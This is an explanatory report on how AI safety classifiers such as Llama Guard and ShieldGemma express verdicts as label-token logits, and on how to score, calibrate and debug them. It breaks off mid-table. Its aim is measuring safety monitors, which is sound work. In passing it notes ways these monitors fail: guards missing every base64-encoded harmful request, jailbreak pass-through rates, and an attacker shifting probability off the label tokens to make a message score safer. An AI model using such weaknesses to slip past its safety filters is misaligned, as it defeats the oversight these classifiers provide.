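# Reading a safety classifier's verdict from the logits of its safe and unsafe label tokens

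## What a guard model is and how a language model produces its next token

A guard model is a language model that developers train or prompt to judge whether a message breaks a safety policy. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for most later guard models. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for help stealing a car. Before the assistant replies, the application sends Llama Guard a prompt that contains the user's message, a numbered list of the forbidden kinds of content, and a request to assess the message. Llama Guard outputs "unsafe" and, on a second line, the code of the violated category, here criminal planning. The application can then refuse the request or hold it for human review.

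A guard model produces the word "unsafe" the same way other language models produce essays and code. At each step, the model computes one number for every item in its vocabulary, and the software around it uses those numbers to pick the next item. The guard model's verdict is one such pick. Researchers can also use the numbers to see how close the pick was, and they can compute similar numbers partway through the network to see where the verdict forms.

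### Judging the prompt and judging the reply

Before guard models, companies had moderation tools, mostly for policing comments and posts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why those tools fit chat assistants badly. Each tool enforced one fixed policy through an interface that didn't let customers retrain it, and none separated the risk in a user's request from the risk in an assistant's answer. With a language model, the policy is part of the input, so a developer can change the rules by rewriting them.

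Prompt classification means judging the user's message, and response classification means judging the assistant's reply to it. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant's reply falls under criminal planning because it suggests stealing one from a zoo. The same model handles both tasks, and only the wording of the instruction changes. For their training data, an in-house team labelled 13,997 pairs of prompt and reply. The team marked 7,228 prompts but only 6,550 replies as safe, so at least 678 safe prompts got unsafe replies.

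Developers mostly place a guard before the assistant, to filter requests, or after it, to filter answers. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, add that researchers also use guards to measure, for instance, how often an attack on a chat model succeeds. An error in a guard can therefore affect a published safety result as well as a product. Guards are small by current standards, at 1 to 9 billion parameters according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), but they still need a graphics processor to run at a usable speed.

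### From text to logits

Nearly all of these models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation in full. A forward pass, which is a single run from input to output, goes as follows.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama Guard's tokenizer, "safe" and "unsafe" are one token each, so a single prediction determines the verdict. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the input. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The residual stream has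 hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer adds two vectors to the stream. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and this is how a word near the start of a user's message can affect a verdict at the end of the input. The feed-forward part works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Writing h(k) for the residual stream after layer k:

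h(k) = h(k−1) + attention output(k) + feed-forward output(k)

Nothing in this step overwrites the old vector. A layer can cancel something that an earlier layer added, but only by adding its negative.

After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector. Llama 2, the model on which Meta built Llama Guard, uses a simple version that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned weight. The result goes to the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary item. Multiplying a row by the normalised vector, entry by entry, and summing gives that item's logit:

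logit(item) = row(item) · norm(h(L))

For the verdict, this final step uses only the vector at the last input position. Information from the rest of the conversation has to reach that position through attention.

### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

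p(item) = exp(logit of item) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary

The example below shows this with a three-word vocabulary and invented logits for two messages, one that plainly breaks the policy and one that is borderline.

| Token | Logit, plain case | Probability | Logit, borderline case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 3.0 | 0.867 | 1.1 | 0.493 |
| safe | 1.0 | 0.117 | 1.0 | 0.446 |
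| the | −1.0 | 0.016 | −1.0 | 0.060 |

Adding 10 to every logit in the plain case gives 13, 11 and 9 but doesn't change the probabilities, because each exponential and the total that divides it grow by the same factor, exp(10). As Ferrando and colleagues note, logits therefore have no absolute scale. A logit of 3 for "unsafe" can be interpreted only relative to the logits of the alternatives.

Dividing one probability by the other makes the point more directly, since the total cancels:

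p(unsafe) / p(safe) = exp(unsafe logit − safe logit)

The difference in the exponent is the logit difference, D. In this report, D is always the unsafe label's logit minus the safe label's logit, whatever words a guard uses for its labels. A positive D means unsafe, a negative D means safe, and zero is a tie. In the plain case, D is 2 and "unsafe" is about 7.4 times as likely as "safe". In the borderline case, D is 0.1 and the ratio is about 1.1.

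Multiplying the logits, unlike shifting them, changes the probabilities. Doubling all three logits in the plain case raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.867 to about 0.982, and "unsafe" remains the most likely token. Two guard models can therefore give the same verdict on every input but with very different probabilities.

LLaDA-Guard, a model by Lek and colleagues, estimates how probable the text of a message would be if its label were "unsafe", does the same for "safe", and subtracts the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first. As with D, a positive score means unsafe, but this score compares two likelihoods of the message, whereas D compares two candidates for the next token.

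### What the printed word leaves out

The usual way to get a verdict is to take the most likely token. In the table, this gives "unsafe" for both the plain case and the borderline case. The output doesn't show that "unsafe" was seven times as likely as "safe" in the plain case but ahead by only a tenth in the borderline case, where a slight rewording of the message might have changed the verdict to "safe".

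Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, compared how much information survives at each stage of this narrowing. They showed images to three models that accept pictures as well as text, asked whether some object was present, and required a one-word reply. They tested what each stage contained with linear probes, which are linear classifiers (a weighted sum with a cut-off) fitted to a model's internal vectors to find out whether some property can be recovered from them. From the residual stream, probes recovered nearly every feature of the scene with almost perfect accuracy, including features that the question never mentioned. The reply carries a single bit. The top two logits, for "Yes" and "No", held a little more, and most of the extra information was relevant to the answer, such as whether noise had degraded the image. None of these models was a guard,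 but a guard's verdict is also one of two words, with a margin between their logits.

An application that keeps the margin can do more than block or allow a message. The filter in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of safety filters for Bangla, refuses a message when its unsafe probability reaches 0.43, sends it for review when no class has a probability above 0.55, and otherwise lets it through. The filter uses a simple logistic model, not a label-token guard, but the same rule works with any graded score. A second setting refuses from 0.35 upwards, for operators willing to accept more false alarms to catch more unsafe messages.

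### Measuring a guard's verdicts

The standard measures of that trade-off are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guard flags. If 20 of 100 messages are unsafe, and a guard flags 25 messages of which 15 are unsafe, its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67, and it is low if either one is low.

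All of these depend on where the operator sets the threshold. Two other measures cover every threshold at once:

- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) comes from plotting recall against the share of safe messages wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe message scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) comes from plotting precision against recall in the same way. Its chance level is the share of unsafe messages in the test set, which makes it hard to compare across test sets.

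Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class and helps in choosing a threshold. They used the probability of the first output token as the score, and Llama Guard reached an AUPRC of 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on replies from their own test set. On ToxicChat, a public set of real user conversations with its own definition of toxicity, it reached 0.626. They couldn't compute AUPRC for GPT-4 because, as they used it, it gave a verdict without a probability, so they had no score to which they could apply different thresholds.

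LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1 on benchmarks that its training had not covered, but its average AUPRC was only close to the best. The two rankings can differ because F1 measures how well a guard classifies examples at one threshold, while AUPRC measures how well its scores order them across all thresholds.

### Two questions about the margin

AUC and AUPRC don't measure how far the size of D can be trusted, because both depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every D in a test set would move the probabilities closer to 50% but leave both areas unchanged. Calibration, meaning whether a stated 90% is right nine times in ten, has to be measured separately. There is already some reason to doubt these probabilities. Lek and colleagues revealed a prompt containing the words "credit card details" to several guards a little at a time and recorded the probability of "unsafe" after each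 addition. The next-token guards became extremely confident when the phrase appeared, even where the rest of the prompt made it innocent, and moving the phrase could reverse the verdict. These were a few chosen examples in a paper that proposes a rival design, so they show that the failure exists but not how common it is.

The other question is at which layer D arises. D is the final normalised vector multiplied by the difference between two rows of the unembedding matrix, "unsafe" minus "safe". Before normalisation, that vector is the sum of the layer outputs in the residual stream, so once the normalising factor is known, D splits into one contribution per layer. D also has the form of a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two rows, though these weights come from the model's own training rather than being fitted by a researcher.

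Evidence from general-purpose models suggests that predictions form gradually. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a separate map for each layer of eight models to predict the final output from that layer's residual stream. Over roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the model's eventual top token was already the leading candidate rose from 20% to 35%. Only about the last fifth of the layers wrote that token in a form that lines up with the unembedding matrix. Applying that matrix directly to an early layer, as the logit lens does, may therefore miss information that is already there. The study used ordinary text, not safety verdicts, and a guard with only two likely outputs may behave differently.

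Finding the information early does not show that the model uses it early, or at all. Ferrando and colleagues warn that a probe's high accuracy shows only that the vectors correlate with the property, not that later layers depend on it. Splitting D into layer contributions has a similar limitation. An early attention layer might copy information about the word "steal" to the last position without changing D, and a later layer might turn that information into a large positive D. The whole effect would then appear under the later layer in the sum.

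## How guard models express a verdict as a label token

The logit difference D measures a verdict only at a position where the model is about to output one of two known words. A general-purpose model asked whether a message is safe might instead begin an apology or a paragraph of advice. To prevent this, developers of guard models put the message into a template, which is fixed text that states the question and the permitted answers, and train the model on thousands of examples that end in one of those answers.

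### Llama Guard's template

Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard's template from four parts:

- The task is an instruction to check for unsafe content in either the "User" messages or the "Agent" messages. This one word switches between prompt classification and response classification.
- The category list gives each forbidden kind of content a code and a name, with a plain description of what the assistant should not do and what it can do. Criminal planning has the code O3 in their example.
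- The conversation contains the messages in order, each with its speaker.
- The output format requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the verdict is "unsafe", a second line must list the codes of the violated categories, separated by commas.

For the conversation about buying a tiger, the correct output is "safe" when the task names the user, and "unsafe" followed by O3 when it names the agent.

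The category codes explain the verdict but can't affect it, because a language model generates text from left to right and the codes come after the verdict. To score a single category, a developer can put only that category in the list and read the score from the first token. Inan and colleagues measured per-category performance this way, running the model once for each category.

This works only if the verdict depends on the list, and a model could easily learn to ignore the list and flag anything that looks bad. To discourage this, Inan and colleagues altered their training examples. In some, they removed a random selection of the categories the message didn't violate, and in others they removed every category it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the code numbers between examples so that the model couldn't memorise which number went with which kind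 of harm.

### How training turns a word into a classification

During fine-tuning, the model processes the filled-in template followed by the correct output. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make each correct token more probable. At the verdict position, the quantity it reduces is:

loss = −log p(correct label)

Because the model computes its probabilities with a softmax, the slope of the loss is p(item) − 1 for the correct label's logit and p(item) for every other item's logit. Training moves each logit against its slope, raising the correct label's logit and lowering the others.

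In the borderline case from the previous section, "unsafe" had a probability of 0.493, "safe" 0.446 and "the" 0.060. If the correct label is "unsafe", the slopes are −0.507, 0.446 and 0.060. A training step therefore raises the "unsafe" logit, lowers the "safe" logit by nearly as much, and lowers the logit for "the" slightly. Over many examples, words that are never correct at this position lose almost all their probability. From then on, the loss for an unsafe message is very close to log(1 + exp(−D)), the loss of an ordinary two-class classifier with D as its score.

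Llama Guard needed only 500 steps of this training, or about one pass through its examples. But the template alone doesn't make a model an accurate classifier. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Llama Guard's template for SeaLLM, a general multilingual model, and tested it on messages in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. Without fine-tuning, its F1 was 0.26. With the same template, training a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed raised F1 to 0.98. The test data came from the paper's own benchmark, so F1 might be lower on other data.

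Granite Guardian, a family of guards from IBM, uses the same kind of training. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) made the whole template the user's message and the label the assistant's reply. They got better results starting from a model that could already follow instructions than from a base model that had only learned to continue text. They suspect that safety training had already taught the instruction-following models to separate desirable from undesirable content, but they didn't test this.

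### What changed up to Llama Guard 4

The rule about the first line has stayed the same through every redesign of the template. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the current version, for Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that can judge a message's text together with an attached image.

Most changes are to the text that comes before the verdict. The original six categories had codes starting with O, and a longer list with codes starting with S has replaced them. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on S1 to S13, which include defamation, elections and privacy, and the list for version 4 also includes S14, abuse of code interpreters. The original instruction was to assess the user or agent "in the above conversation". Since version 3, the instruction has been to assess only the last message from that speaker, which matters in a long chat where only an early message broke the rules.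 Meta also requires developers to leave out the assistant's reply when classifying a prompt. When classifying a response, developers must include both messages, because the user's request provides context for the reply.

The newer templates are also wrapped in the chat format of the underlying Llama model, which uses special tokens to mark whose turn it is. These tokens differ between versions 3 and 4. The tags around the category list and the conversation look like special tokens but are ordinary text.

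Each of these versions also has a different underlying model. The first used Llama 2 and its tokenizer, and Llama Guard 4 shares a tokenizer with the Llama 4 models. A program can't assume that the token ID for "unsafe" in one version is the same in another.

### ShieldGemma and the meaning of "Yes"

ShieldGemma, Google's family of guard models, answers "Yes" if a message violates a policy and "No" if it doesn't. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the prompt starts by describing the model as a policy expert, then gives the message and a written policy, such as a ban on hate speech, and ends with a question about whether the message violates that policy. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No".

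"Yes" here means a violation, so D is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. Someone who assumes that "Yes" means the message is acceptable will flip the sign of D. That mistake is easy to notice on labelled data because it turns an AUC of 0.87 into 0.13.

Google's example contains one policy, but the model card has four, one each for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Checking a message against all four in this format takes four queries, each with its own value of D, and a "No" applies only to the policy in that query. Policies for classifying prompts cover what the prompt contains or requests, while those for classifying responses cover what the chatbot generates. Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how a policy describes its principles.

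Such choices can matter a lot. When Padhi and colleagues gave the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma model only the dangerous-content policy and used a threshold of 0.5, they measured an F1 of 0.181 on ToxicChat, while Google reports 0.694 for the same model and benchmark. The narrow policy isn't the only possible cause, since Google used the threshold that gave the best F1, and Padhi and colleagues counted jailbreak attempts as harmful along with toxic messages. Padhi and colleagues' AUC was 0.851, so the model still scored harmful messages above harmless ones fairly well, and a lower threshold would probably have closed some of the gap.

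The ShieldGemma prompt ends with a request to "walk through step by step" after the answer. Like Llama Guard's category codes, this explanation comes after the label and can't change it. Google designed the model to run in what it calls scoring mode, where the application reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and doesn't need the explanation.

### Other label vocabularies

Granite Guardian also answers "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" means that the risk defined in the prompt is present. The risk doesn't have to be a safety violation. Under one of the model's risk definitions, "Yes" means that the reply makes a claim unsupported by the documents the assistant received.

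WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, judges whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) located its verdict on the request after the words "Harmful request:", which the model has to output first. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name that makes the same three judgments but writes out its reasoning before it gives any label.

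| Guard | Unsafe / safe label | Text before the first label | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | unsafe / safe | two newlines | one, plus category codes |
| ShieldGemma | Yes / No | none | one per policy |
| Granite Guardian | Yes / No | none | one per risk definition |
| WildGuard | affirmative / negative answer | "Harmful request:" | three |
| GuardReasoner | harmful / unharmful | reasoning of varying length | three |

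In guards with three verdicts, the refusal verdict can be mistaken for a verdict on harmfulness. GuardReasoner's refusal labels are "refusal" and "compliance", and neither indicates whether the content is harmful, because an assistant can refuse a harmless request or comply with it.

### Finding the verdict position

If a guard's output starts with the label, the verdict position is the last token of the input. If fixed text comes first, the verdict position is later, and a researcher can find it in three steps:

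1. Fill in the guard's own template, including the tokens that open the assistant's turn.
2. Let the guard generate complete outputs for a few messages, and note any text that always comes before the label.
3. Add that text to the end of the filled-in template. The last token of this longer input is the verdict position, and a single forward pass gives D.

For WildGuard, the third step is to add "Harmful request:" to the input. The guard would have generated those words anyway, so supplying them saves time without changing the classification task.

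The software that fills in the template can also change the position of the verdict token. Padhi and colleagues describe "safe" or "unsafe" as the first token that Llama Guard models generate, but Zhang and colleagues found two newlines before the verdict of Llama Guard 3. These descriptions can both be correct, because the model doesn't have to generate the newlines if the software already puts them after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

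A duplicate token at the start of the input can cause a similar problem. Many tokenizers automatically add a beginning-of-text token, but the formats of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard already contain one. Zhang and colleagues turned off the automatic one because the duplicate would shift every later token by one position.

### Choosing the right token identifiers

Once the position is right, the program must also look up the right two logits. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "safe" with and without a leading space are separate vocabulary items, each with its own row in the unembedding matrix. Zhang and colleagues therefore put the space at the start of the label rather than at the end of the preceding text. Inputs that end in a space are rare in the guard's training data, and the usual label token, which already includes a space, would add a second one.

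Capital letters also produce separate items. "Yes" and "yes" have different logits, and Granite Guardian's scoring method adds up the probabilities of such variants.

Looking up the label on its own can also fail if the tokenizer adds its beginning-of-text token to every string. The encoded forms of "safe" and "unsafe" then both start with that token, so a program that takes the first identifier of each compares the token with itself, and D is zero for every message. It is safer to tokenize the whole template with a correct answer at the end and take the identifier at the label's position.

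Some labels have no single token. Llama Guard's tokenizer keeps "unsafe" whole, but another might split it into "un" and "safe". The probability of the whole word is then a product:

p(unsafe) = p(un) × p(safe, given un)

If a tokenizer splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe", and the model gives "un" a probability of 0.80 and then "safe" a probability of 0.99, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.792. Getting the second probability takes another forward pass, with "un" added to the input. When that probability is this close to 1, the probability of "un" alone is a good approximation for the whole word. Using the last piece instead would be a serious mistake, because it is the same as the safe label. Labels can also share their first piece, as "harmful" and "harmless" would if the tokenizer split both after "harm". The next token then distinguishes them.

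### Label mass and the guard that seemed to block nothing

Reading the label logits at the wrong position can produce an error that looks like a real result. Zhang and colleagues ran into this while testing whether guards fail to recognise disguised harmful requests or recognise them and let them through. They first read the two label logits at the start of the output, but one of their guards emits two newlines before its verdict, so they measured a block rate of zero for it. After they corrected the position, this guard, which the newlines identify as Llama Guard 3, blocked 98 of 100 harmful requests in plain text.

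An invented example shows how this happens. The message is harmful, and the guard is about to output two newlines and then "unsafe".

| | Start of output | After the newlines |
|---|---|---|
| Newline logit | 20 | 0 |
| "safe" logit | 5 | 5 |
| "unsafe" logit | 4 | 9 |
| D | −1 | 4 |
| Label mass | 0.0000004 | 0.9999 |

At the start of the output, the model gives nearly all its probability to the newline. The labels still have logits, as every vocabulary item does, and "safe" happens to have the higher one. D uses only the two label logits, so its value of −1 looks like a mild verdict of safe even though the newline outranks both labels.

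Label mass is the total probability that the full softmax gives to the label tokens:

label mass = p(unsafe) + p(safe)

The label mass should be close to 1 at the correct position of a well-trained guard. Here it is less than one in a million at the start of the output, so the model wasn't producing a label at that point. Zhang and colleagues now report the average label mass for every run, and they treat a value that isn't close to 1 as a fault in the format rather than a finding about the guard.

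The check was especially useful in their study because some of the zero block rates were real. Neither guard blocked any of the 100 harmful requests written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Without the label mass, a block rate of zero could mean either that the guard missed every request or that the program looked for the verdict in the wrong place.

Low label mass can have a harmless cause, such as a guard that puts much of its probability on "yes" when the program counts only "Yes". Label mass also stays near 1 if someone swaps the two labels or mistakes WildGuard's verdict on the reply for its verdict on the request, so a high value doesn't prove that the verdict is being read correctly. Average label mass can hide a few messages that triggered an unusual output, so it makes sense to check the lowest values too.

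### Guards that reason before they answer

GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before the label, so the text before the label differs between messages, whereas everything above assumes that it is the same. Liu and colleagues collected about 127,000 examples with known labels and had GPT-4o write the reasoning that led to each label. They then trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to output the reasoning followed by the labels.

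When a guard reasons before giving its verdict, a forward pass over the input predicts the first word of the reasoning. The label logits at that position don't reflect the verdict, just as Llama Guard 3's don't before its newlines. Adding a fixed piece of text doesn't help, because the guard has to generate its reasoning first and the label's position depends on how long that reasoning is. Liu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model generated an average of 260 tokens and took about 36 milliseconds per query, compared with 17 tokens and about 14 milliseconds for a guard trained on the same data without reasoning.

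Once the reasoning exists, one can add it to the input and compute D at the label as before. But this D belongs to the message and that particular reasoning together. The probability of "unsafe" for the message alone is an average over everything the guard might have written:

p(unsafe | message) = sum over all reasonings R of p(R | message) × p(unsafe | message, R)

The guard could generate far too many different chains of reasoning to sum over, so in practice we estimate this probability by running the guard several times with random sampling. If 7 of 10 runs end in "harmful" and 3 in "unharmful", the estimate is 0.7. But D might be strongly positive in each of the 7 runs and strongly negative in each of the 3, because the guard has usually settled on a verdict in its reasoning before it produces the label. A large D in one run therefore doesn't rule out the opposite verdict in another.

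Such reversals do occur. Liu and colleagues sampled several outputs for each training example and selected examples where some outputs were correct and others wrong. They built between 14,000 and 23,000 training pairs from these examples, depending on model size, and used the pairs to train the guard to prefer the correct outputs.

Reasoning does seem to improve accuracy, although how much depends on the comparison. Averaged over the three tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.83 after its first stage of training on reasoning. That is about 16 points higher than the guard trained on the same sources without reasoning, which reached 0.67, but only about 4 points higher than another guard without reasoning, which was trained only on WildGuard's data and reached 0.79.

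## Computing an unsafe score from the label logits

A program can compute a score from the two label logits at the verdict position by comparing them only with each other, as Google's example code for ShieldGemma does, or with the logits of the whole vocabulary, as a popular recipe for Llama Guard 3 does. The two scores are usually close for a well-trained guard, but they measure different things and can rank messages differently.

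### Pairwise and full-vocabulary probabilities

The pairwise probability is a softmax over the two label logits alone. With u for the unsafe label's logit and s for the safe label's:

pairwise probability = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u) leaves only the difference between the logits:

pairwise probability = 1 / (1 + exp(s − u)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)) = sigmoid(D)

A D of 0 gives 0.5, a D of 2 gives 0.881, and a D of −2 gives 0.119. Inverting the formula recovers D from a pairwise probability p as log(p / (1 − p)).

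The full-vocabulary probability divides exp(u) by Z, the sum of the exponentials of every logit in the vocabulary. Multiplying and dividing by exp(u) + exp(s) splits it into two familiar parts:

exp(u) / Z = [(exp(u) + exp(s)) / Z] × [exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))] = label mass × sigmoid(D)

Suppose D is −2 and the label mass is 0.6. The pairwise probability is 0.119, and the full-vocabulary probability is 0.6 × 0.119, or 0.072. The remaining 0.4 of the probability is on tokens other than the two labels.

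If the label mass were the same for every message, the two scores would always rank messages identically. They can disagree when it varies, as in this invented pair:

| | D | Pairwise | Label mass | Full-vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.60 | 0.072 |
| Message B | −2.4 | 0.083 | 0.99 | 0.082 |

A's pairwise probability is 1.43 times B's, but B has the higher full-vocabulary score because its label mass is 1.65 times A's.

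Neither score handles low label mass well. The full-vocabulary score makes a message look safer when the guard's probability shifts from the labels to other tokens, which an attacker could exploit if they can cause the shift. The pairwise score ignores the shift. It therefore makes sense to store D and the label mass separately, and to treat a message with low label mass as unscored.

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) checked whether choosing the pairwise or full-vocabulary probability affected their results. They asked seven general-purpose models to classify images, with or without text, as safe or unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same task with the same labels. The pairwise probability for a single input had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the wordings, depending on the model and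 benchmark. The models made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied most. This remained true in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark when they used the full-vocabulary probability, so the pairwise calculation didn't create the pattern. Variation in label mass had no consistent relation to mistakes. These models weren't trained guards with a fixed template, and a guard's scores may well be steadier.

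### ShieldGemma's scoring code

Google's model card for ShieldGemma includes a short program that scores the message "Create 20 paraphrases of I hate you" against a policy on harassment. It works as follows:

1. Insert the message and the policy into ShieldGemma's template and tokenize the result.
2. Run one forward pass, which gives a full set of logits at every position.
3. At the last position, take the logits for "Yes" and "No", in that order.
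4. Apply softmax to those two numbers and print the first.

The program prints 0.7310585, and log(0.7310585 / 0.2689415) is 1.000, so the "Yes" logit was 1 higher than the "No" logit. The model therefore assigned "Yes" (a violation) about 2.7 times the probability of "No". The program doesn't compute the label mass, but that would take only one more softmax, over the whole vocabulary at the same position.

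Taking the last position is correct for a single message but can fail for a batch. To process several messages together, a tokenizer pads the shorter ones to the length of the longest. If it adds the padding at the end, the last position of a short message contains padding, and the logits there are not the ones for the verdict. Padding at the start avoids this.

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, which puts many guards behind one interface, uses the same calculation for ShieldGemma. According to its documentation page *ShieldGemma*, the score is the probability of "Yes" computed from the two logits, and a message passes if its score is below a default threshold of 0.5. The library gives no score for Llama Guard 3. According to its Llama Guard page, it generates the guard's answer and looks for the word "unsafe" in the text.

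### Reading Llama Guard's probabilities

Llama Guard users have worked out their own scoring code on Hugging Face. In *Tutorial*, LuisVasquezBSC gives code for Llama Guard 3 that fills in the chat template, adds two newlines so that the label comes next, applies softmax to the entire vocabulary and takes the probability of "unsafe". For a conversation about how to kill a process in Linux, the code prints 0.00004006, and the model generates "safe".

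If the label mass was close to 1, this probability corresponds to a D of about −10.1. The conversion depends on the label mass, which LuisVasquezBSC doesn't report. The same probability would mean a D of −9.4 with a label mass of 0.5, and −5.5 with a label mass of 0.01. Some indirect evidence suggests the mass was near 1. Under that assumption, D is exactly −10.125, a multiple of one eighth, and the model's number format tends to produce such multiples, for reasons explained below.

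Another mistake is to use the probability of whichever token the guard generated as the unsafe score. In *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, ctdfuji asked for example code for Llama Guard 2, and one answer printed the probability of each generated token. It showed 0.9747 for "unsafe" on a conversation where the reply recommended getting drunk as a cure for low mood, and 0.9998 for "safe" on the same Linux conversation. Sorting by these probabilities, highest first, would put the harmless conversation on top.

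The probability of "safe" limits the probability of "unsafe". If "safe" has probability 0.9998, then "unsafe" has at most about 0.0002, and D is at most about −8.3, allowing for rounding. The exact value of D is unknown because the remaining 0.0002 could belong to any token.

The code in a later reply in the thread looks up both labels directly, but it uses token 39527 for "unsafe" instead of 39257, the ID shown in the earlier output. It would print a tiny "unsafe" probability for nearly every message, including harmful ones. The code would seem to work on harmless messages, where "safe" would have nearly all the probability, but on harmful messages the two probabilities would add up to almost zero, and this low label mass would expose the error.

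### Adding up different spellings

Granite Guardian's score counts several spellings of each label. Padhi and colleagues take the 20 most likely tokens at the verdict position, ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces, and add up the probabilities on each side:

Y = sum of p(token) over the top-20 tokens that contain "yes"

N = sum of p(token) over the top-20 tokens that contain "no"

probability of risk = Y / (Y + N)

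They write the last step as a softmax over log Y and log N, which gives the same fraction because the exponential undoes the logarithm. The equivalent of D is log Y − log N.

Summing the probabilities of each label's spellings can change the verdict. Suppose the guard gives "No" a probability of 0.40, "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.25 and "no" 0.01. Comparing only the capitalised labels gives an unsafe score of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Including the lowercase spellings raises it to 0.55/0.96, or 0.57. The most likely token is still "No". Granite Guardian takes its printed label from the first generated token, so it would print "No" alongside a risk probability above one half.

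The code in IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.1 2B* (2024) counts only tokens that match the label exactly, ignoring spaces and capitalization. Searching for tokens that contain "no" would also catch "not" and "know", though the two methods should give nearly the same score for a guard that almost always answers "Yes" or "No".

The limit of 20 tokens matters more. If "Yes" is in the top 20 and "No" isn't, the code treats the probability of "No" as practically zero and returns a risk of 1. Two messages with very different values of D can then have the same score. If neither label is in the top 20, the code returns 0.5, which looks like a borderline verdict even though the guard didn't produce one. Padhi and colleagues note that the sum can cover the whole vocabulary instead, which would avoid both problems.

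IBM Research's own examples are less extreme. A reply that suggests hiding rotten eggs in a friend's apartment gets a risk of 0.915 (D is about 2.4), and a reply that contradicts its source document gets 0.996 (D is about 5.5).

This code needs changes to work with later versions. In IBM's examples for Granite Guardian 3.3, the model writes "yes" or "no" between a pair of score tags, and it can write its reasoning before them. The program therefore has to find the position after the opening tag and read the logits there.

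### Several policies and a third label

ShieldGemma gives one score per policy, so a developer who checks four policies has to combine four scores. The simplest way is to take the highest. Inan and colleagues did this for the commercial moderation tools they compared with Llama Guard. Those tools gave a score for each category but no overall score. Taking the highest D gives the same ranking as taking the highest pairwise probability, since the sigmoid preserves order.

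Another option treats the policies as independent and calculates the probability that the message violates at least one:

combined score = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)

For scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the maximum is 0.4 but the combined score is 0.80. The combined score is probably too high, because a message that counts as harassment often counts as hate speech too, and the formula treats those as separate evidence. The maximum has a milder version of this problem. If each policy alone wrongly flags 2% of safe messages, all four together can wrongly flag up to 8%. A developer can reduce this by giving each policy its own cut-off, subtracting it from the policy's D, and taking the maximum of the results.

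Some guards have more than two labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard family from Alibaba's Qwen team that uses "controversial" in addition to "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose the three labels have probabilities of 0.45 for "controversial", 0.30 for "safe" and 0.25 for "unsafe". D is then −0.18, a mild verdict of safe, although "controversial" and "unsafe" together are more probable than "safe". A strict application can add "controversial" to "unsafe", which gives a score of 0.70, and a lenient one can add it to "safe", which gives 0.25. In both cases, the log of the ratio of the two groups' probabilities replaces D.

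### Numbers as labels

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, replace the two labels with a scale of numbers. SelfGrader asks an ordinary chat model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 100, with some graded examples in the prompt. It then takes the logits of the 101 number tokens at the first output position, applies softmax to them, and computes the average grade:

grade = sum of v × p(v), for v from 0 to 100

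The method needs a tokenizer that stores each of these numbers as a single token. SelfGrader also prompts the model a second time with the question reversed, so that a high grade means a benign request. It keeps only the 20 most likely grades in each answer, then averages the malicious grade with 100 minus the benign grade. The system blocks the request if this final score is above 50.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SelfGrader let through 2.5% of the jailbreak attempts, averaged over six kinds of attack, and wrongly blocked 1.9% of benign requests. Both the examples and the second question were important:

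| Version | Jailbreaks let through | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
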